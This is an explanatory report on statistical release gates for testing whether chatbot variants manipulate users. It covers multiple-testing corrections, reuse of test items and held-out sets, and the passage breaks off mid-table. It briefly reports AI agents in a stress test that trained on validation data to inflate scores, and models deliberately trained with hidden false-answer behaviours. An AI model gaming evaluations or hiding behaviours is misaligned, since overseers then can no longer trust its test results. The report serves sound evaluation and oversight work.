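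A company should be cautious about claiming this discount. It cannot know the correlation in advance, and changing one sentence may alter a chatbot's behaviour completely. Similarity between variants also leaves the average number of false passes unchanged, at 50 × 3.2%, or 1.6 per batch in this example. A batch of near-copies is less likely to contain a false pass, but when it does, it tends to contain several. Counting every variant adds so few items that it is usually better to count them all.

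### The log and the rule

These corrections require a log of what the company tried. For every variant, the log should give the version it came from, what changed and why, and who or what made the change. It should list every run of the manipulation test, including interrupted ones, with the date, the items, the version of the judge and the number of failures. It should also note which earlier results the variant's makers had seen. The test software can record most of this automatically, which is safer than asking engineers to record their own failures.

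The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators who revise a test's procedure record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance excludes tests of propensity, so it does not directly cover a manipulation gate. The same records are still useful there, because changing the judge's instructions can turn a failing variant into a passing one.

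The company should also write its decision rule before it sees any results. The rule needs to fix

- the limit, the items, the judge and the pass mark;
- which variants belong to the batch, and over what period the company counts them;
- how the company will correct for their number;
- whether it allows retests or early stopping, and on what terms;
- which other measures a variant must pass, and who may overrule the result.

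The pass mark depends on the period over which the company counts variants. If the company holds the chance of a false pass at 5% for each monthly batch, the chance of at least one over a year could reach 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To hold it at 5% for the year, with 50 variants a month, the company has to correct for all 600 variants.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) illustrates why the batch has to be defined first. It corrects for eight highlighted comparisons but discloses that its researchers chose those eight after the results were available. The proper correction would depend on how many comparisons they might have highlighted, which is hard to reconstruct. A product team would have the same problem if it decided, after a bad round of tests, that the 30 failed prompts had only been experiments.

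### Choosing a correction

Dividing the allowed 5% by the number of variants is called the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false pass in the batch, at or below 5%. It works whether or not the variants' results are independent, and the company can announce the pass mark in advance. For most release gates, these advantages outweigh the drawback that the correction is slightly too strict.

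The Šidák correction assumes independent results, which allows a slightly higher chance per variant. For 50 variants, that chance is 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or 0.1025% instead of 0.1%, and the pass mark stays at 7 failures. Variants tested on the same items are rarely independent, so there is little reason to use the correction here.

Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and also works with dependent results, but it never passes fewer variants and often passes more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be at most 0.05/50, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. Once a p-value is too large, that variant and all the remaining ones fail. After 40 variants have passed, at most 10 false passes remain possible if those 40 were correct, so the method can divide the 5% among 10. A variant that meets the Bonferroni pass mark can still pass at once, but the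 result of one that narrowly misses it depends on how the others did, so the company may have to test the rest of the batch before deciding.

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the company ranks the variants in advance, tests each in order at the full 5% level and stops at the first variant that fails. In the running example, every variant could then keep the original pass mark of 12 failures. The ranking must not use results from this test, but it could use results from an earlier test with different items. The method suits a company with three or four serious candidates. With 50, a sound variant near the top that failed by chance would block every variant below it.

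The false discovery rate, a looser standard, is the average share of manipulative variants among those that pass, counting the share as zero when none pass. For independent results, the Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps this rate at or below 5% by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/50. All variants up to that rank pass. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method allows any kind of dependence by dividing the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5.

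Suppose 40 of the 50 variants have at most 7 failures each on the 200-item test. Four others have 8, 9, 10 and 12 failures, and the last six have at least 15 each.

| Method, at 5% | Variants that pass | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44 | A single variant, tested once |
| Bonferroni | 40 | A release gate with a pass mark set in advance |
| Šidák | 40 | The same, if the results are independent |
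| Holm | 42 | A complete batch, judged together |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 44 | Early screening, if the results are independent |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 43 | Early screening, with any dependence |

Farzaneh and Simeone explain that controlling the family-wise error rate allows a company to choose among the passing variants after the test in any way it likes. If there is at least a 95% chance that no manipulative variant passed, there is at least that chance that the most engaging variant that passed is not manipulative by the test's definition.

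Controlling the false discovery rate gives no such protection. In the earlier calculation of selection by engagement, 2.7% of passing variants were manipulative, which would satisfy a 5% standard, yet the most engaging of 100 variants was manipulative 17.8% of the time. This looser standard is reasonable for choosing which of 1,000 prompts to test more fully, but poor for making the final decision.

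Screening often has no fixed batch because new prompts arrive every day. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a method called SAFFRON for hypotheses that arrive one after another. SAFFRON tracks how much error it can still allow, uses that allowance on plausible candidates, and adjusts its threshold as results come in. An automated loop could screen prompts this way and send those that pass to a stricter test.

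Farzaneh and Simeone tested the corrected approach on image classifiers with 12 possible settings and an error limit of 20%. When they chose the setting with the lowest measured error, it exceeded the limit in 53% of 100 trials, compared with 3% when they first applied a Bonferroni correction. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because, in the one run they report in detail, the setting with the lowest error also passed the corrected test, so both approaches would have chosen it. The theoretical guarantee doesn't depend on this experiment, but the 53% is weak evidence about how much an uncorrected gate would let through.

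### Many variants and many measures

Trying many variants makes a false pass more likely. Requiring one variant to pass many measures does not increase that risk, but it makes a sound variant more likely to fail. Teams that treat both as "multiple testing" may correct for the wrong error.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work through the difference for A/B tests at Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. The company's rule for releasing a change requires a clear improvement in at least one success metric and a pass on every guardrail metric. (It also requires that no metric has clearly got worse and that the experiment ran properly.) Each success metric adds another chance to pass by luck, so the rule divides the 5% false-positive rate among them. The guardrails don't need this division, because a harmful change still has to pass the guardrail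 on the metric it harms, and adding other guardrails can't make that easier.

However, a good change can fail any one of the guardrails. If there are ten independent guardrails and a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each one, it has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the test's power, its chance of passing a change that should pass. They divide the allowed chance of wrongly stopping a good change among the guardrails and the success criterion, which usually requires more data.

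The same method works if the manipulation test has a separate pass mark for each of seven kinds of situation. With 50 variants, the company still allows each variant a 0.1% chance of a false pass on each kind, without dividing it by seven. But a sound variant with a 95% chance of passing each kind would pass all seven only 70% of the time, if the results were independent. To have a 95% chance of passing all seven, it needs about a 99.3% chance on each. With a limit of 10% and a true rate of 3%, that takes about 370 items per kind, or 2,600 in total.

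If a variant instead had to satisfy only one of three judges to be released, each judge would add another chance of a false pass, so this rule would require the opposite correction.

Spotify's guardrails use non-inferiority tests, which also put the burden of proof on the variant. A variant passes only if the data rule out the null hypothesis that it has made the metric worse by at least a stated margin. Earlier, the invented company's new variant passed its guardrail on complaints because a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% could easily have been chance. If the company had instead required evidence that complaints had risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, the same variant would have failed, because with 20,000 users per group the data could only rule out a rise of more than about 0.33 points.

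The company would need about 61,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of passing a variant that leaves complaints unchanged. A team that cannot get that many users will be tempted to widen the margin. The company should base the margin on how much harm it is willing to accept, and state it in the written rule. Spotify's framework covers one variant against one control, so a company that tries many variants also has to correct for the number it tries.

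### Related items and error bars

The 200-item example assumes that every item provides separate evidence, but real tests often contain groups of related items. For example, the evidence on sycophancy suggests writing each situation twice, once for a calm user and once for an upset one, which creates pairs of related items. Replies from the same conversation are also related.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between results in the same group of items. On three published tests, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the ordinary one. Mandujano Reyes found ratios of about 1.4 to 2.1 in simulations with different degrees of similarity within groups. The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the square of this ratio, so at a ratio of 1.9, a 200-item test gives about as much information as 55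 independent items.

Correlation between test items can undo the correction for many variants. Suppose the 200 items are 40 situations, each written in five ways, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of items is then 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67. A variant at the 10% limit would have 7 or fewer failures about 3% of the time, compared with 0.05% if the items were independent. Tightening the pass mark from 12 failures to 7 would therefore leave the company with almost the same risk it started with.

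Asking for several replies to each item reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, a second reply to every item reduces it by a third, and no number of extra replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Four replies to each of 200 items should not count as 800 items in the binomial formula. A company that can afford more testing will usually gain more from adding new situations than from adding versions of existing ones.

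Official guidance now covers some of this. *New Report*, issued by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A release gate concerns the wider population, since users won't repeat the test's 200 items. Performance on that population is more uncertain, so it needs a wider interval. The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. This model often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

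*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST also published a draft on running automated benchmark tests, with comments open until the end of March 2026. Such guidance mostly concerns what models can do. The International Network's document, which states that focus explicitly, advises evaluators to use power analysis, as in the calculation of 300 items above, to judge whether a test is large enough. None of this guidance specifies what rate of manipulation a company should accept.

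### Looking at the results early

The company may want to stop testing as soon as a variant looks safe. Suppose it tests a single variant and checks the results after 100 items and again after 200, using the 5% level both times. The variant then passes with at most 4 failures at the first check or 12 at the second. A variant at the limit would pass 2.4% of the time at the first check and 4.7% of the time overall, compared with 3.2% if the company had checked only after 200 items. More frequent checks would raise the overall rate further.

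One remedy is to plan a small number of checks and make each stricter. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated ten evenly spaced checks in tests for worsening metrics, using a method that keeps the total error within the intended level. A company can also divide its error allowance equally among the planned checks, which is simple but somewhat wasteful.

Farzaneh and Simeone describe another method, the e-process, which allows a check after every item. It works like a bet against the claim that the variant is manipulative. For the running example, the stake can start at 1, multiply by 0.97/0.90 (about 1.078) after each clean reply, and multiply by 0.03/0.10 (0.3) after each manipulative one. These multipliers suit a sound variant with a true rate of 3%. For a variant at the 10% limit, the average multiplier is

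0.90 × (0.97/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.03/0.10) = 1,

so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet of this kind ever turns 1 into 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. With 50 variants and an overall allowance of 5%, the company can therefore pass any variant whose stake reaches 1,000.

A variant with no manipulative replies would pass after 93 items, and each manipulative reply would add about 17 more. A variant with a true rate of 3% would need about 190 items on average, fewer than the 300 in the fixed design, though by chance it could need many more.

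This also lets engineers legitimately retest a variant that narrowly missed the pass mark. They can keep adding fresh items, as long as they continue from the current stake instead of resetting it to 1. Rerunning the same items doesn't count as fresh evidence, for the reason Miller gives.

### Errors that no correction removes

All of these methods account for luck but assume that the judge recognises manipulation reliably. An imperfect judge can let through more manipulative variants than a lenient pass mark would. If the judge misses 30% of manipulative replies, a variant that manipulates in 10% of its replies will have a measured rate of 7%. If the test allows at most 7 failures in 200 replies, the variant's chance of passing rises from 0.05% to 2.7%. A company that has checked its judge against human ratings can correct for this by calculating the pass mark from a measured limit of 7%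 instead of 10%.

The adjustment cannot be made for manipulation that the judge never counts. The International Network warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A company could therefore easily leave out hints that there is one more thing to say, which were the strongest tactic in the farewell experiment.

Suppose that ten of the 50 variants manipulate at the 10% limit in ways the test measures, and an eleventh manipulates only through hints that the judge ignores. With a pass mark of 12 failures, an average of 1.32 manipulative variants pass, 0.32 from the ten and 1 from the eleventh. Lowering the pass mark to 7 reduces the average to about 1.005. The eleventh variant still passes under every correction described here because its p-value is close to zero.

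## Telling whether a reused test still works

Even if a company sets the right pass mark for every batch, its test can stop working. After a year of releases and several hundred variants, steadily low scores may mean that the variants are less manipulative, or that the test no longer detects the manipulative ones.

Scores on a reused test can become misleadingly high in three ways. Selection happens when the company tries many variants and keeps those that score well, some of which were only lucky. A leak happens when test items reach the engineers or get into the data that a model learns from. Training on the test means using its items, or very similar material, to change the model. An engineer who reads the failed replies and rewrites the prompt does a bit of all three. The distinction still matters because a longer test greatly reduces the effect of selection but does little about a leak.

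### Image tests and public contests

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and the common view was that this must have inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new versions of two tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, from the original sources with almost the same procedures, then running models from the past decade on both the old and new versions.

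Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If later models' gains had depended on the particular images in the old test, each point gained there should have corresponded to less than a point on the new test.

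Models probably scored lower on the new ImageNet test because its images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily paid workers had agreed on what each photograph showed. Average accuracy ranged from about 12 points below the original test to 2 points above it. So a drop on fresh items is weak evidence of overfitting unless the fresh items are as hard as the old ones. The experiment also can't rule out that all the models' scores on the original test were inflated equally.

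The same group offered two explanations for the lack of overfitting. One is that researchers may have unintentionally limited what they learned from each test result, much as *The Ladder* (2015) proposed limiting what contest competitors learn from each submission. The other is that the models were too alike for selection to exploit the differences between them. The experiments did not favour either explanation.

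Machine-learning contests hosted by Kaggle allow a more direct comparison. During a contest, competitors see a public ranking based on one part of the test data, and Kaggle uses the other part for the final ranking. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a 2019 study of these contests by Roelofs and others found that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the final one, even with thousands of teams in a contest.

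In one exception, a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows several contests with large gaps between public and private scores, although it selected them for that reason. People can evidently overfit a reused test on purpose, though they do so by accident less often than one might fear.

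### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many variants there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants privately shortly before it released Llama 4.

This resembles a company choosing among its own variants, and the resulting score is too high for the same reason. New prompts don't prevent this. Chatbot Arena users submit them every day, but each variant receives a limited number of votes, so some score too high by chance.

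The size of the effect is harder to establish, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores and used simulations and small experiments instead. In one place the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are hard to reconcile. Part of either gain would be legitimate, because the simulated variants differed in real skill and testing several could find a better model. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

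The researchers entered the same model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The gap is unsurprising because the margins of error were about 20 points either way, but a developer who published only the higher score would have moved ahead of four other models by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

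The paper also measured the effect of training on Arena data, which is separate from the effect of choosing among variants. When Arena data made up 70% of a model's fine-tuning examples instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Choosing among a few dozen finished variants is unlikely to raise a win rate that much.

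### Choosing among checkpoints

Training a model produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer usually keeps one, which is close to choosing among product variants. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured how much of the apparent benefit of choosing is luck. The study used 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, the researchers randomly split the test items in half 200 times, each time picking the checkpoint that did best on one half and scoring it on both.

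On the half of the test items used for choosing, the winner beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points. On the other half, its lead was only 0.05 points, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.34, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. Chang and colleagues call the difference between the two leads "same-item optimism".

This is another case of the optimizer's curse, which requires neither a leak nor training on the test. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of the same effect when researchers choose among prompts.

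Two other papers checked their own choice of checkpoint and found little inflation. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained language models to describe hidden behaviours planted in them. They compared up to eight checkpoints on 100 prompts, also with 200 random splits, and the scores on the unused halves were within 0.003 of the reported ones (on a scale from 0 to 1). This agreement is limited evidence, because if the same checkpoint wins on nearly every split, its average score on the unused halves has to be close to its score on the whole set. Still, a consistent winner is a sign that luck did not decide the choice.

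In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. They compared the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test. Across six tasks, choosing the checkpoint by its test score raised that score by 0.000 to 0.019 out of 1, with the largest difference on the task where the model performed worst.

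### What makes the effect large or small

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Selection inflates a score when luck separates the candidates more than real quality does. Suppose the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of s, and luck adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's score is better than its true rate by an average of

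m × e² / √(s² + e²),

where m is the average best of that many draws from the standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for 50 candidates.

If 50 variants manipulate in about 10% of their replies and the test has 200 independent items, the standard error e of each score is about 2.1 percentage points. If the variants are all equally manipulative, the lowest score will be about 4.8 points too low, so a true rate of 10% will look like about 5%. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest score will be about 3.5 points too low. With the same spread and 10,000 items, it would be only 0.1 points too low.

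The rebuilt ImageNet test had 10,000 images, and the models' accuracy on the original ranged from 21% to 83%, so luck could make little difference. In Chang and colleagues' study, the test halves had 250 to 2,000 items, and the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by only 3.5 points. Kutsyk and Zieliński used far fewer items and found almost no inflation, probably because some of their checkpoints were clearly better than others. So a small test alone is not enough to cause a large effect.

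The formula covers a single choice among finished candidates. Feedback over many rounds can do more damage, because each score helps people decide what to submit next. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak, and notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The Ladder method was designed to limit this leak, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in it that led to severe overfitting when the sample was small.

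### How far this applies to manipulation tests

None of these studies examined a manipulation test that a company had reused to decide on releases. Any conclusion about such a test is therefore inferred from other kinds of test, and there are reasons to expect worse results.

Manipulation tests tend to have hundreds of items rather than tens of thousands, and an imperfect judge adds errors that labelled photographs do not. Product teams also often compare variants that differ by only a sentence or two, so the real differences may be small. But the test only has to pass or fail each variant. If the company never ranks variants by their manipulation score, luck matters only for those near the pass mark. Telling engineers only "pass" or "fail" also reveals much less than showing them the failed replies.

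The most important difference from the image contests is that a company selects for engagement after applying its manipulation test, which may favor manipulative variants that the test missed. In the contests, people selected for accuracy, so even a lucky winner was usually a good classifier. In the earlier example with 100 variants, selecting for engagement raised the chance of a manipulative release from 2.7% to 17.8%, even though the test was as accurate as on its first day. A company could have this problem without any inflation in its scores, so it needs to check for both.

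### Compare used and fresh items

The easiest check uses results the company already has. It can split the test items in half at random, apply its usual release rule to one half, and look at the chosen variant's rate on the other. Repeating this a few hundred times, as Chang and colleagues did, shows how much luck contributes to the choice. This check won't reveal a leak or the effect of rewriting prompts, because the engineers may have seen the items in both halves.

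To tell whether a reused test still works, the company needs items that nobody has used. Ideally it would write 600 items at the start, choose 300 at random for the test and lock the others away. The two sets would then differ in difficulty only by chance. If the company writes the new items a year later, it runs into the ImageNet problem, because they may be better at provoking manipulation than the old ones. It can adjust for this by also testing a few old variants built before the original test existed.

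Suppose the current product manipulates in 3% of replies to 300 used items and 8% of replies to 300 fresh ones. The 5-point gap has a standard error of about 1.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. But an old variant scores 6% on the used items and 8% on the fresh ones, which suggests that the fresh items are about 2 points harder. The other 3 points could be due to reuse. Their standard error is about 2.8 if the four scores are independent, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,500 items in each set, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 and a 3-point difference would be fairly convincing.

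The company should run some rejected variants on the fresh items too, because the pattern across variants helps to identify the cause.

| Likely cause | What the fresh items show |
|---|---|
| Selection by luck | The winner does worse, but the average for its whole batch hardly changes |
| Leaked items, or prompts rewritten to suit them | Variants built after the leak do worse, even on reworded versions of old items, while earlier variants do not |
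| Training on similar material | Variants do well on fresh items of the same style and worse on other kinds, such as long conversations |
| Harder items | All variants do worse, including those older than the test |

These patterns can overlap. Majhi and colleagues, for instance, found that their cheaper classifiers confidently labelled as harmless 72% of attacks from sources absent from the training data. Choosing a different checkpoint would not have fixed that, because the classifiers had never learned to recognise such attacks.

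The company can also compare trends over several releases. If the measured rate falls from 6% to 2% on the used items but only from 8% to 7% on the fresh ones, each point of improvement on the used items corresponds to a quarter of a point on the fresh ones. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the corresponding figure was 1.1 points. Fresh items also become less reliable once people start using them to make decisions, so the company should not run this comparison for every variant.

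### Submit one variant twice

Singh and colleagues' method of entering the same model twice works just as well inside a company. Someone resubmits a variant under a new name, and the people who run the test treat it like any other. If the two results differ by 3 points, a 3-point difference between two different variants is little evidence that they behave differently.

One pair of scores gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so resubmitting about ten variants is better. The company squares the difference within each pair, averages the squares, halves the average and takes the square root. The result is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score, which is about 1.9 points if the differences are typically about 2.7 points. The lowest score among 40 equally manipulative variants would then be about 4 points too low.

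Running the same items again measures only the variation in the model's replies and the judge's verdicts. To also measure the variation that comes from the choice of items, the second run needs different items of the same kind. The duplicates should go in the log, and a duplicate's pass must not be used to justify releasing a variant that failed. Close agreement between duplicates doesn't show that the test works, since a test that can't detect a tactic will miss it both times.

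### Watch engagement and test scores together

Suppose that over six releases, the winning variant's gain in next-day return grows from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the measured rate of manipulation stays just under 2%. The company would see this pattern if each round found more effective manipulation that the test misses, but also if the engineers were getting better at improving the product.

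Some innocent explanations are easy to check. The best of 100 variants will usually show a larger gain than the best of 10, so the company should compare batches of similar size. It should also check whether faster replies or new features could explain the gain. Flat scores may only mean that every variant now does well on the test, so the test no longer separates them. This is common in other areas of AI. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched together.

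If none of this accounts for the gain, staff should read conversations from the A/B test to find out where the extra use comes from. Extra messages after the user has said goodbye are a bad sign, while extra questions about new subjects are more reassuring. Staff should also check large gains this way when the trend is flat, because the manipulative share of passing variants can rise with the size of the gain. The pattern can justify an investigation but can't establish whether a variant manipulates.

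### Plant manipulative variants and count the misses

The most direct check is to build manipulative variants, run them through the test and count how many pass. When the company is designing the test, trying one variant for each tactic can expose a blind spot. The company can also estimate the miss rate, and whether it is rising, by testing many such variants at regular intervals.

Suppose the company plants 30 manipulative variants and the test catches them all. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

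p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If the test catches all 30 variants, the company can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 9.5% of such variants. That limit is almost as high as the 10% miss rate in the earlier example with 100 variants. A test that misses 5% would still catch all 30 more than a fifth of the time.

| Planted variants, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
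|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the test catches every planted variant, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number planted. With 30 planted variants, that limit is about 10%, and a single miss raises it to about 15%.

These figures assume that the planted variants are independent examples of the manipulation the company cares about. Thirty rewordings of one guilt-tripping prompt provide much less evidence than 30 independent variants, and catching one tactic may be only weak evidence that the test will catch another. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried an existing method for exposing hidden behaviours on two models with very similar ones. It scored 1.00 on the model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0.00 on the model that switched to French altogether. A company that wants to limit the miss rate to 5% for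 each of seven tactics therefore needs 59 planted variants per tactic, or 413 in all. An automated program could write these easily, but running them all on a 300-item test would require nearly 124,000 replies.

Someone also has to confirm that each planted variant manipulates, since a model may not follow its instructions. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this before using their models. One model they had trained to give false answers gave misaligned replies 24.7% of the time in the conditions meant to trigger the behaviour, and 0.7% of the time otherwise. They also included a model with no hidden behaviour. A company should likewise include some variants that don't manipulate, because a test that fails every variant would catch all the manipulative ones without distinguishing them from the rest.

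When a planted variant passes, the company can test it on more items of the same kind. If its rate rises above the pass mark, it probably passed by luck, and a longer test would help. If the rate stays near zero while human readers can see the manipulation, the test is failing to detect it.

Repeating the exercise shows whether the test is getting worse. Suppose the test catches all 30 variants in January but misses 5 of 30 new ones in July. If the test had not changed and the two sets were equally hard to catch, all five misses would fall in July only about 2.6% of the time. The comparison is only fair if the July variants are new but no more subtle than the January ones, which is difficult to arrange. Including a few unchanged variants from January helps show whether the judge has changed.

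Because planted variants tend to be cruder than selected ones, the real miss rate may be higher than the measured one. The company can make planted variants more realistic by adding manipulation to its own most engaging variants, or by using past releases that turned out to manipulate users. The staff who run the test should not know which variants are planted, but those variants must be marked in the release system so that none can reach users. If engineers adjust the judge until it catches every planted variant, they have trained it on that set and need a new set to measure the miss rate again.

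## Held-out sets and limits on what they reveal

Fresh items lose their value once engineers start using them, so a company has to reserve some only for a final check. These items form the held-out set, which the people who build and choose variants never see. The items used for everyday testing form the working set.

The company chooses a variant in the usual way, using the working set as its manipulation test. Someone outside the product team runs that variant on the held-out set only after the choice is made, and only once, against a pass mark fixed in advance.

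Chang and colleagues followed this order in part of their checkpoint study. For 12 new training runs on common-sense questions, they fixed their choices of checkpoint before scoring them on 4,000 separate questions. Checkpoints chosen by accuracy on 1,024 questions scored 0.87 percentage points higher on the separate questions than those chosen using 32, so a company that shrinks its working set to enlarge the held-out set will choose less well. But even the checkpoints chosen using 1,024 questions beat the final ones by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance.

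### What a second test gains

In the earlier calculation, a variant that passed the manipulation test and raised engagement by more than two units had a 16.2% chance of being manipulative. The odds are 0.162/0.838, or 0.193. Suppose the held-out test also passes 10% of manipulative variants and 90% of sound ones, and that the two tests' results are independent within each type. Passing the held-out test multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, to 0.0215, which is a 2.1% chance.

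The company would get the same 2.1% if it ran every variant on both sets before looking at engagement, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever evidence comes first. Looking at engagement first lets the company use the held-out set once instead of 100 times.

The second test helps less if it misses the same things as the first. A variant that manipulates only in ways that both tests miss passes the second test 90% of the time, just as a sound variant does. If every false pass on the first test is of this kind, the chance that a winner that passes both tests is manipulative stays at 16.2%. If half are, a manipulative winner passes the second test half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the chance falls only to 9.7%.

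When one pool of items is split at random, the two halves will almost certainly share blind spots, because both come from the same list of tactics and usually have the same judge. A random split is still the best way to measure how much reuse has inflated the scores. For the final check, it is better to use items written by different people and scored by a different judge. A company that can afford it should keep both a randomly split set and an independently written one.

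### Who holds the items and what they report

Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch should hold the held-out set. Software should restrict access to it, because people can easily break a rule against looking by accident. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models and kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace. The agents could use the data only through a program that scored their models.

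In a separate stress test, the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding errors to it. Of 102 saved models, 38 scored over 10% better on that data than on data the agents had never seen, often because an agent had trained on the validation examples. Few product teams would give such an instruction, but an automated loop that writes prompts and can read the test might overfit in much the same way. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), which studies programs written by a language model in a search loop, argues more generally that a test item stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised can identify it.

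Chat products can leak held-out conversations in less obvious ways. The product may log them with all its other conversations, which engineers read and later training runs use. If the variant or the judge runs on another company's model, that company also receives the held-out conversations.

The holder of the held-out set should tell engineers only whether a variant passed or failed, and keep the measured rate and the replies in a sealed record for auditors. The drawback is that engineers whose variant fails don't learn why and have to look for the fault in the working set, where it may not show up.

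### When the winner fails

With the pass rates above, the winner fails 23% of the time (0.162 × 0.9 + 0.838 × 0.1), and more than a third of the winners that fail are sound. A team whose best variant fails will want to try again.

If the winner fails the held-out test, the safest response is to keep the current product until the next batch. Trying the runner-up uses the held-out set again, but this does little harm if the company ranked its finalists beforehand and the holder of the set tests them in that order. If each finalist has the same 16.2% chance of being manipulative and their results are independent, the first one to pass still has a 2.1% chance of being manipulative. The company should fix the number of tries in advance and tighten the pass mark to account for them, as it does for a batch. It should also check whether the runner-up contains the same change as the failed winner,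 in which case the failure is evidence against both.

Editing the failed variant and sending it back is riskier, because the new version depends on an answer that came from the held-out items.

### Why each answer leaks information

*The Ladder* describes an attack on contests that shows how much a competitor can learn from very little feedback. Say a contest hides 1,000 yes-or-no labels. A competitor submits 100 lists of random guesses and learns only whether each list got at least half the labels right. The competitor keeps the lists that did and combines them by majority vote. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up the small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list will score about 57% on those 1,000 labels but only 50% on any others.

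An engineer who keeps the sentences from prompts that passed and drops those from prompts that failed is unintentionally doing something similar to submitting random guesses, even though the prompts themselves aren't random.

A standard bound limits the damage. If a variant owes nothing to the n held-out items, and the items are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says that its measured rate of manipulation differs from its true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). If the engineers could submit any of T variants, the chance that the measurement is this far out for at least one of them is at most T times as large. Setting 2T exp(−2nε²) equal to δ, the risk the company accepts, and solving for ε gives

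ε = √((ln T + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

T includes variants that the engineers would have submitted if the answers had been different. In principle, they could list before the first test what they would submit after every possible series of answers. This list doesn't depend on the held-out items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each entry. Adaptive reuse makes the list longer, which loosens the bound.

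Take 1,000 items, 100 queries (variants submitted for testing) and 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05.

- If the company fixes all 100 variants in advance, T is 100.
- If each variant can depend on all the earlier pass/fail answers, there is one possible first variant, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on. T is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹, or 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.
- If the company retires the set at the fifth "fail", most of those series of answers can't occur. T is C(100,1) + C(100,2) + … + C(100,5), or 79,375,495.

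| How the company chooses what to submit | Error bound with 1,000 items | Items needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.06 | 1,700 |
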